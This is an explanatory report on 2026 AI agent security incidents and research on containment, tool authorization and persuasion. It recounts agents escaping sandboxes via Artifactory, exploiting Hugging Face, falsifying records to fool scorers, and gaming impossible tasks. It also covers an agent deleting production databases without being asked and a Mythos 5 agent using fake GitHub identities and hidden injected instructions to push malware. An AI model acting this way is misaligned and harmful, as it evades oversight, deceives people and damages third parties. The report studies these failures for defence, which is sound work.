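Later events involved both broken boundaries and valid access. In the table, "breach" means agents exploited a flaw in software that should have stopped them, and "mismatch" means the relevant check accepted a request it was built to accept.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Left messages in Artifactory with credentials that OpenAI had issued | Mismatch |
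| 26 May | Used a flaw to make Artifactory contact the internet for them | Breach |
| 26 May | Wrote to Hugging Face through OpenAI's web-access service, using other people's exposed credentials | Mismatch |
| 26 June | Used another flaw to become administrators of Artifactory | Breach |
| 8–9 July | Regained internet access through the rebuilt Artifactory | Breach |
| 10 July | Found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them | Mismatch |
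| 11–13 July | Exploited flaws in Hugging Face's servers | Breach |

The flaws in Artifactory mattered so much because OpenAI's network rules allowed connections to it. On 9 July an agent that had taken control of the machine hosting its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked that attempt, but the agent then got out through Artifactory, which had its own internet access. Anthropic's idea of a capability grant applies here too, but an approved service may also have functions that its owners don't know about.

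JFrog could fix the flaws once OpenAI had reported them, but patching would not have affected the case in the third row. OpenAI ran WebCache, the web-access service, to give some research tasks internet content under central controls. Agents used six credentials, which the credentials' owners had exposed online, to create a repository on Hugging Face, and then built a relay there for further requests. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this episode to the July intrusion, but the episode shows that a service intended for gathering material can also carry data out.

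At Hugging Face, the agents used the exposed credentials and a series of flaws to run their own code on 41 servers. They took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that on 19 July they also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. That same day, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used it to make themselves administrators. The means of attack had passed from one test to another through the shared service, without a message from any agent still running.

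OpenAI first wrote that the agents attacked to get the solutions to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a general way to produce the solutions, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in gained them nothing.

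### What the monitoring caught

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team observed an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, two weeks before the first intrusion into Hugging Face's servers, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning for machines on the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

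The third warning came after heavy agent activity caused Artifactory to fail on 4 July. Responders found an unauthorised administrator the next day, took the service offline and blocked the known routes. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the evaluations, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

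The June alert met the conditions for a useful check better than the network rule did. It revealed the suspicious behaviour in time, and responders correctly identified the source. The failure was organisational, and a better sensor would not have corrected it. The people who had the information decided not to act on it, and others later made decisions without it.

OpenAI had a monitor that might have made the danger harder to dismiss, but had not used it on the evaluations in the incident. The monitor uses AI models to read other models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write as they work. Many agents described their actions openly. One wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential, called this "arguably unauthorized", and went on to consider the goal. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

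That estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, and a monitor tuned on one incident may do less well on the next. The agents also tried to falsify their records to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, whereas OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors receive. This disagreement matters for any plan that relies on these records.

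### What OpenAI changed

Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. The company then blocked the research sandboxes' access to Artifactory and later removed the service from them, which closed that channel whether or not further flaws remained. High-risk work now runs in virtual machines with two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. Technical controls stop this work from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, except through a cached web service for specific tasks. OpenAI allows other research to fetch live pages only case by case. It has also added controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

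A second network layer limits the damage when agents exploit an unknown flaw in the first, but it does less to stop them from passing messages through a store that both layers let them use. The cached web service therefore needs the scrutiny that Artifactory did not get. OpenAI would have to know whether one agent's requests to the service leave any trace that another agent can find.

OpenAI now requires automated review of the chain of thought in all reinforcement learning and evaluations where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The default was the reverse on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. OpenAI is also building a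 way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert.

Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say stronger controls will not be enough as agents improve. OpenAI's findings suggest one reason. Agents facing an impossible task kept searching for other ways to get a passing score, and some earlier training had rewarded them for succeeding through unintended routes. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI is now training models to recognise a broken task and stop. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

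## Valid tool calls that do the wrong thing

OpenAI's package service accepted the agents' messages because the requests carried a valid credential. A credential shows that a program has some authority, but not whose wishes the program is carrying out. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it is led to use its authority for someone who lacks it. The name comes from an incident around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

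*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, with some inessential details changed. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics on which language features people used and saved them to a file in SYSX, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler passed this name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

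The operating system had identified the compiler correctly, and the compiler had the permission. A stricter identity check would not have helped, because the compiler's identity did not show whose authority it was using. Tymshare had authorized it to write statistics and the user had authorized it to write the output, but it had no way to indicate which authorization applied to a given write.

Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler could refuse to write output in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, which solved this case, but other programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that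 both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not hand over one for the billing file because the user had none.

### An agent with two sources of text

An agent that manages someone's email or payments is in the compiler's position. It acts with its user's credentials while reading messages, web pages and documents from people who have no authority over the user's accounts. The compiler took only a file name from outside, in a fixed place, but a language model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one stretch of text, and either can affect what it does next.

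Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, give the example of an agent that can use its permission to read email either to summarise meeting notes or to extract password reset links, depending on what the messages lead it to do. They call the general problem a mismatch between trust and authorization, because the agent becomes less trustworthy when it reads hostile text but keeps the permissions it had when it logged in.

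The security company Reco demonstrated this with a customer database. It planted a fake routing note in a sales lead's record, with an instruction to look up a different company's deals. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had instructions to treat such records as data and flag any commands in them. It ran the query anyway, explaining that it wanted to avoid disturbing an existing deal. The agent had permission to run the query, and the database could not detect that the note had prompted it. This is one example from a security vendor's own testing, so it gives no failure rate.

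### What each step of a call verifies

Suppose a shop gives an agent a key to its payment service. A message that appears to come from the shop's finance department asks the agent to update the account that receives the shop's income. The new account belongs to a thief. If the model falls for it, the call passes through these steps:

| Step | What the step verifies |
|---|---|
| The model writes the tool's name and the new account number | Nothing outside the model |
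| The framework, the program around the model, looks up the name | The agent has a tool with that name |
| The framework checks the arguments | The account number has the right type |
| The payment service checks the key | The key is genuine and covers changes to payout accounts |
| The service changes the record | The record exists and the new value fits |

Every check in the table gives a correct result, but the thief still gets the money. No step compares the new account with a list of accounts the shop owns. The model could have done this with such a list, but the rest of the system would still have depended on the model's judgement.

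The service's reply then goes back to the model, which may make another call in response. Many agents call their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A reply can contain text written by a stranger, as in Reco's test, so an agent can start with a trustworthy request and receive its first hostile instruction several calls later.

### Which tools, and which values

Two kinds of control can limit what an agent does with its tools. A capability gate determines which tools an agent may call, regardless of the argument values. (The word "capability" is broader here than in Hardy's paper, where a capability refers to one particular object.) Per-call authorization permits or blocks each call before it runs, based on the action, the object and the argument values.

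Capability gates work well for tools that an agent never needs. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites tests of an MCP proxy that removes forbidden tools from the list an agent receives. When only the prompt restricted the tools, agents made unauthorized calls at rates between 48.5% and 68.5%. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt reduced the rates to between 4.0% and 37.0%, and removing the forbidden tools reduced them to zero. But a shop that wants its agent to update payout accounts cannot remove the tool that does it. Once the tool is available, the gate permits the agent to enter a thief's account as well as the shop's.

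*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of several popular frameworks, including LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the toolkit that lets agents use the payment company Stripe. All four limited which tools or actions an agent could use, but by default none checked the concrete values in a call against a policy and refused the call if the check failed.

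In LangChain and LangGraph, the framework finds the tool by name, usually checks the form of the arguments, and runs it. Developers can attach code that observes the call, but its return value does not block the call. They can also add a human approval step, which is not included by default. LlamaIndex also checks that the tool name exists and passes the model's arguments to the tool. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and a key with restricted scope, but within those limits it forwards the amount, customer and other values the model supplies.

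To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic built a LangChain agent's payment tools on top of a simulated merchant and fed the framework a fixed model output that changed the payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call, and the account changed. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the identical call through ScopeGate, a program written for the study that makes these checks:

- The policy must list the tool.
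- Any restricted value, such as an account, must be on a list of approved values.
- An amount of money must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
- Where the policy demands it, the call must come with an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request.

ScopeGate blocks everything else, including calls that cause an error in the gate. It blocked this call because the attacker's account was not on the list, and the tool never ran.

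The gate works only if the model cannot influence the list. If a model could add approved accounts, the same injected text that changed the call could also change the list. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from any model's output, even indirectly, and that the policy stay fixed during a conversation.

The tests of ScopeGate are encouraging but small. ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attacks, which included misspelled tool names, invisible characters and odd amounts. One of these attacks had got past an earlier version by giving the amount as NaN ("not a number"). Every comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that refuses amounts above the ceiling lets it through. In another test, a language model made 40 attempts to get past the gate and was told the reason for each refusal. The gate refused all 29 unauthorized calls and allowed the two legitimate ones. The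 other nine were malformed.

The gate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate control. Ten calls are too few to establish that it rarely refuses legitimate ones, since a gate that wrongly refused a quarter of them would still allow ten in a row about 6% of the time. Mellafe Zuvic presents the refusals as results for these attacks and this budget, and stresses that the gate does not prevent prompt injection or dangerous text. The audit did not cover the internal code of Stripe's remote MCP server, which may make further checks.

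The frameworks' developers have a reasonable defence, because a general library cannot know which bank accounts a shop owns. Mellafe Zuvic accepts that the frameworks leave this check to whoever builds the agent, and does not report the gap as a software vulnerability. A framework could still refuse to run a payment tool until the agent's builder supplied a rule for checking the values.

An approved value can also be the wrong one. If an injected message persuades an agent to refund $50 to a real customer the shop owes nothing, both the account and the amount may pass the checks. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a gate that also checks where protected values came from, so it can allow a payment the user requested and refuse a recipient the agent found in a document.

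### Password resets for strangers

Meta's support assistant for Instagram shows what can happen when a company doesn't check the values in a tool call. The assistant helped people who had lost access to their accounts, and could email a password reset link. In its *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta explains that the system did not properly check that the email address a person provided belonged to the account. It sent the link to that address when it should have rejected the request. Anyone who asked could take over an account whose owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

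Instructions spread on the messaging service Telegram on 31 May 2026. According to Krebs on Security (2026), vandals briefly put pro-Iranian images on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. Meta discovered the problem the same day, but the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks earlier, and list 20,225 people affected. The true number may be lower. Meta told Nebraska that its count for that state was an upper bound, because some account owners may have reset their own passwords.

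Krebs on Security reported that the instructions showed how to trick the chatbot, while SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* says that the hackers simply asked it. Meta says that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate code path. Meta has an obvious interest in saying that its AI was not to blame, but its explanation fits the reports, since the attackers needed no elaborate argument.

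Whichever account is right, the assistant was a confused deputy. It had Meta's authority to start a password reset and used it for people with no right to the account. The attacker was the user, so the attack didn't need hidden text. A more suspicious chatbot might have refused some of the requests, but checking the address in each request against the one on file would have stopped them all, however persuasive the conversation.

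Two-factor authentication protected the people who used it because it applied at login, after the faulty password reset. An attacker with a stolen link could change the password but still lacked the second factor. Meta switched off the assistant, cancelled outstanding links and made the affected accounts pass a new security check. It said it would repair the email check before bringing the tool back.

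### A deletion that nobody asked for

An agent can also misuse valid credentials when no attacker is involved. In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost the production database its customers depended on. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, had been using the programming tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, one API call deleted the database and its backups, causing a 30-hour outage.

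Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and decided that deleting a storage volume was a reasonable step. It found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to send a delete request. The token was valid and gave access to everything in the account, so Railway's API carried out the request, as it would have for an ordinary deployment script.

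Railway already had a safeguard for this mistake, but only on its website. When someone deleted a volume there, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing the data, so the person could change their mind. The API, which programs used, erased the data immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions too.

A gate such as ScopeGate inside the agent's framework might not have helped, because the agent wrote its own web request with a token it had found. Unless the framework also controlled shell commands, the request would not have passed through the gate. A token limited to one project or environment would have stopped the request whether or not it went through the gate, provided the token excluded the production database. Railway offered such tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that its interface did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token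 with too much access.

Accounts of the damage conflict. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, records significant data loss. Railway says it recovered the database and that the customer has all its data. The backups seemed to be gone because deleting the volume also removed them from Railway's interface, but the company kept separate copies for disasters. The agent's call looked irreversible to the customer, and Railway could reverse it only because it had these copies, which the customer's token could not reach.

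### Permitted calls that add up to a leak

Calls that are harmful only in combination are a harder problem for per-call authorization than the individually harmful calls described so far. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a company's salary file to answer managers' questions, and to email an approved supplier about deliveries. A gate checks the file's name and permits the read, then checks the supplier's address and permits the email. If the agent puts the salaries in the email, both decisions follow the gate's rules, but the company has leaked its payroll to the supplier.

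A gate that also searches the email for salary figures would catch a direct copy. But the agent might summarise the figures, put them in another form or split them across several messages. It could also pass them to a second agent that was never allowed to read the file. Lee and Lee list this relay as a separate threat from the combination of permitted actions, because a rule about file access does not control what one process sends to another.

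The number of combinations grows faster than the number of tools. An agent with 20 tools that read private data and 10 that send data out has 30 tools for a security team to examine, but 200 ways to pair a reading tool with a sending tool. Adding one more sending tool creates 20 new pairs. Longer sequences add further possibilities. For example, an agent that can request password resets and read its user's email can get into accounts whose passwords it was never given.

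Amounts can accumulate in the same way. The algorithm that Mellafe Zuvic published for ScopeGate compares each payment with a ceiling but keeps no running total. With a ceiling of $100, it would allow 50 refunds of $90 to an approved customer, a loss of $4,500, as long as each refund had its own idempotency key.

Lee and Lee write that "a stateless per-action evaluator cannot see a plan", where "stateless" means that the check keeps no memory of earlier calls. They suspect that combinations of permitted calls are the most important of the threats they list, because a planning agent works by breaking a goal into permitted steps. Their design does not address this problem, but it shows how much a rule can miss even within one call. They tested a requirement to protect certain fields in trade documents. When the requirement appeared only in the prompt, the fields reached the model in all 105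 cases. When a program enforced it on the tool's output, the fields reached the model in none, but sensitive values outside the named fields still got through in all seven cases that contained them.

Shi and colleagues go further and argue that checking whether a step will lead to harm means predicting the agent's whole future, which brings back the halting problem. But a gate does not have to predict whether an email will follow when the agent opens the salary file. Like Fred Schneider's monitor, it can record that the agent has opened the file and restrict what the agent sends afterwards. This will also stop harmless emails unless the gate can detect which ones contain the private data.

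### Whether better models will remove the problem

Many of these attacks work only if a model follows a stranger's instructions, and models have become much better at refusing. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported the security firm Gray Swan's results for that model, released in late 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% over ten attempts and 63% over 100. In mid-2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a web browser.

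OpenAI's results from August 2026 show a similar pattern. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time when they came directly from the user and 3.77% of the time when they were hidden in emails, web pages and other material. Progress has continued since then. Anthropic called its September model, Mythos 5.1, its most robust so far on an outside test of hidden instructions.

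Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can usually send another email. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For Opus 4.5, with p at 4.7%, this predicts 38% for ten attempts, fairly close to the measured 33.6%, and 99% for 100 attempts, far above the measured 63%. The attempts were evidently not independent, and repeated attacks kept failing in some situations. This helps the owner of a single agent in such a situation, but it helps less when an attacker can choose among many agents. If attacks succeeded against 2.0% of 10,000 agents within 15 attempts each, the attacker would control calls from about 200 of them.

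A result from one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt had a 17.8% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. No attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which is a strong result for those scenarios but does not establish the rate for a payment tool or a customer database.

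Many companies will also choose a cheaper model for routine work. Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models with attacks that presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. On average, the 12 low-cost models attempted the action in 60.3% of cases, compared with 18.9% for the 15 leading models. Results varied widely between models, and some leading ones did badly. Cheap models in 2027 may also resist these attacks as well as the best models of 2026. Until then, results from a leading laboratory's newest model are weak evidence of how an agent running on a different model will behave.

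Some of the harm would still occur even if a model never obeyed a stranger. Nobody injected an instruction into the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, or into the one that cancelled a gym member's booking. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reports a similar case from July. Claude Opus 5, which had withstood every attack in the browser test, mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups saved only part of the data.

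A more careful model might have checked which environment the database belonged to before deleting it, and a company should prefer such a model. But better judgement only makes bad calls rarer. It doesn't limit the damage each one can do. If a model with an unrestricted token makes mistakes a tenth as often but the company gives it ten times as many tasks, the company can expect to lose as many databases as before. A token that cannot delete the production database prevents that loss however often the model makes mistakes.

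## People as the route: boxing arguments, persuasion and approval

An agent whose token cannot delete a database could still get it deleted by persuading someone whose token can. Writers on AI safety discussed this route long before agents had tokens, in debates about boxing, the proposal to make a powerful AI safe by restricting its contact with the world. A machine with no network connection cannot call an API, but its operators read what it writes, and they have passwords, money and colleagues who trust them.

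### Why isolation does not limit the effect

The argument against relying on a box is that an AI affects events outside it through the people who read its output, however well the box is sealed. People build an AI because they want something from it, such as a diagnosis or the design of a machine. To benefit, somebody has to receive an output that depends on the system's work. That output will influence what the reader does in the world, since an answer that could never change a decision would be of no use.

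The philosopher David Chalmers came to a similar conclusion in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He considered developing advanced AI inside a simulated world, with nothing leaking out and as little as possible about the real world leaking in. An AI that knew nothing about its makers would find it harder to manipulate them. But Chalmers conceded that a completely leakproof simulation would be pointless, because nobody could observe it without letting information out. A system that has never learned about human beings also can't help much with medicine or law. It is too late to keep today's language models ignorant of people, because they learn from human writing.

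In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle would probably be safer than an AI with freedom to act, but still potentially dangerous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished physical containment from informational containment. Physical containment stops the machine from affecting the world except through its intended output. It might include a metal cage that blocks radio signals, in case the machine found a way to transmit with its own circuits. Informational containment restricts what comes out through the intended output. Engineers can improve the cage without making the answers less useful, but every restriction on the answers removes some of what people wanted from the machine. Lampson's bill posed the same problem, except that an oracle's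 users read its answers and act on them.

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) applied the argument to testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly human breadth of ability. A careful developer would test such a system before using it, but the test could be dangerous because a system with certain goals would have reasons to tamper with the test environment, copy itself to the internet or convince its operators to do something harmful. Babcock et al. therefore asked how to build a container for safely testing a system whose motives are unknown. A government laboratory encountered this problem in July 2026.

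The argument shows that isolation does not limit the effect, but not that an AI will try to manipulate anyone or that its readers will give in. Harm follows only if the system produces a harmful output, the reader fails to recognise it (no algorithm can recognise harmful output in every case), and nobody else steps in. How often people give in is an empirical question, and the first well-known attempt to answer it was a game.

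### Chat games about letting an AI out

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, began playing the part of a boxed AI against "gatekeepers", people who thought they could keep one locked up. His page *The AI-Box Experiment* sets out the rules. The players exchange text messages for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper wins by not agreeing to release the AI. The gatekeeper may use any argument, ignore good ones, or drop out of character, but must keep talking until time is up. The AI player may not offer anything real, such as a payment after the game, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper chooses it freely. Afterwards, both players may reveal the result but not the conversation.

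Yudkowsky chose opponents who said they could not imagine even a superhuman AI persuading them. The first two let him out. He later played three more games for much larger sums and reported in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008) that he won the first and lost the other two.

These games are evidence against the claim that no argument made over a text link could ever get a determined person to open the box. At least three people who had believed something like this changed their minds, and their opponent was only human. But the results are nearly useless for estimating how often gatekeepers would give in. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases in five games would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. They weren't a random sample, and nobody outside the games can read the conversations to find out what worked. The gatekeepers also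 knew that no real AI would go free, so they lost only some money and pride by giving in. A real gatekeeper would have far more reason to refuse, but might also face a far better persuader for months instead of two hours.

### What narrower answers cost

Defenders of boxing can reply that free conversation is an unnecessary risk. They would let the system answer only in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which puts a measurable limit on its influence. An answer of *n* bits can select one of at most 2ⁿ messages, so one yes-or-no answer lets the system choose between two messages, and 20 let it choose among about a million. A single bit leaves no room for flattery, threats or hidden instructions to another program.

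Restricting an AI to a few possible messages does not limit the damage that one of them can do. If engineers ask whether a chemical plant is safe to restart, a false "yes" could kill people. The restriction keeps the AI's influence small only if the people asking would be safe with either answer, and then they have less to gain from asking. They also lose the explanation that might have shown them the answer was wrong.

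Narrower questions also help because people can sometimes check the answers without trusting the machine. It is hard to find the factors of a large number but easy to multiply them together. A program can likewise check each step of a formal mathematical proof. Being persuasive gives a machine no advantage on questions like these. But most of what people want from an AI can't be checked this way. A doctor has no comparable check for a ten-year treatment plan, and a company that asks for a business strategy will learn whether it was good only after following it.

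An operator could also restrict access to a few trained readers. This leaves fewer people for the AI to persuade and makes it practical to have each reader watch the others. But the readers have to share what they learn, such as a cure for a disease, for it to help anyone, and people who hear it from a trusted colleague may be less suspicious than the first readers were. Restricting access also excludes outside experts who might notice a mistake.

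*Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes rewarding an oracle only for answers that nobody reads, so that it gains nothing by writing an answer for its effect on a reader. In a few randomly chosen cases, a device hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic process later scores it against what happened. People use the answers from the other cases, which earn no reward. The design works only for questions whose true answer becomes available without human judgement. The oracle also predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction, so a forecast of a bank's collapse would ignore any run on the bank that publishing the forecast would cause. Finally, the design assumes that training with this reward produces a system whose only goal is that reward.

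These replies all reduce the risk for an AI that answers questions, but none suits an agent that writes emails or comments on other people's software, because that work requires writing free text to many readers.

### How far models can change minds

Researchers can now measure how persuasive an AI is without relying on role-play. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the recent experiments. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. When the researchers combined the techniques that worked best, the model moved people by about 16 points on average compared with a control group, and by about 26 points if they had started out disagreeing.

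Additional training aimed at persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added very little. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, and the models that did this best also made more false claims. In the conversations that the researchers followed up, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained a month later, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about four.

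In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 Americans to short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political leaning. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of the comparisons where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, the researchers could not distinguish its effect from that of a human. They measured opinions only right after the debate, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

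Firmly held opinions moved less. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a model that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments on elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

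### From an opinion to an act

Someone moving a slider on a survey risks nothing, but someone who releases an AI, approves strange code or sends money can lose their job, and colleagues may object first. An average shift of 10 points in political opinion therefore doesn't show how many people would do something harmful for an AI, and these experiments don't measure how well a gatekeeper would resist one.

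Two other experiments come closer because they measured what people did. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) describes a quiz with 1,242 participants and money at stake. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human with a cash incentive, argued for a right or a wrong answer. Participants followed Claude about 68% of the time and the humans about 60% of the time, and those who followed Claude to wrong answers earned less. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues sent 101 volunteers emails designed to make them click a link. Ordinary spam got clicks from 12% of recipients, while emails researched and written by an AI got clicks from 54%, the same as emails by human experts. The groups were small, and clicking a link is a minor act,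 though many real break-ins start that way.

The opinion studies leave out cases like the phishing result, where the recipients didn't have to adopt a new political view or agree to do harm. They thought they were opening something relevant to their work. People with ordinary values can cause serious damage if they are wrong about the facts, so an AI that deceives them doesn't need to be good at changing their convictions. The Anthropic employee who ran a colleague's prompt in February 2026 was in the same position.

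Averages also mislead because someone trying to get past a human check may need to persuade only one person, and can choose whom to approach, whereas a political campaign has to move many people slightly. A survey might find that 99% of people refuse a harmful request. But in an organisation where any one of 200 employees can approve a transfer, if each independently had a 1% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree is about 87%.

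### False identities on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, saw an agent try to influence strangers in this way in July 2026. AISI was measuring how well seven models could attack simulated networks. Each agent had to retrieve protected data, called the flag, from one of two networks. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of these runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

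AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the filters that the developers use to block dangerous hacking. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. The day after AISI disclosed the attacks, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called them "entirely unsurprising" given the open access and missing filters.

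The most serious run began with an error in the instructions. SC World's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains that AISI had two versions of the challenge and gave some agents on the harder one the prompt written for the easier one. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that this prompt put the intended route off limits and made the task very difficult, if not impossible, within the rules. The error cannot fully explain the misbehavior, because AISI found that some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

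After its permitted attempts failed, the agent noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub. It searched the site and chose myNetwork, a project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. The agent believed the machine downloaded software from this project, so it planned a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software the target will later install.

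The agent opened a GitHub account through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and submitted a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. The change looked like a fix for a crash but contained code for installing malware. It would take effect only if a maintainer, one of the people in charge of the project, accepted it. The agent also emailed both maintainers under invented identities and sent them files. In a bug report on another project by the same developer, it hid instructions meant for the developer's AI coding assistant.

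Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, read the pull request and warned publicly that it contained malware. The agent denied this. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it then replaced the malicious code with a new variant while claiming to have corrected an accident. It also created a second account, which it used to pose as an ordinary user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of its reasoning that Willison reproduces, the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting from this account "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It then used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification.

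Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI, and he told Reuters that the replies made him begin to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in his own sandbox, used Claude to help assess it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The agent briefly gained access to the sandbox while he was testing. The maintainer then closed the pull request for security reasons. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the agent was still pressing the maintainers when it used up its budget of tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes text.

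AISI only discovered this on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They found no real-world harm. AISI has since committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls.

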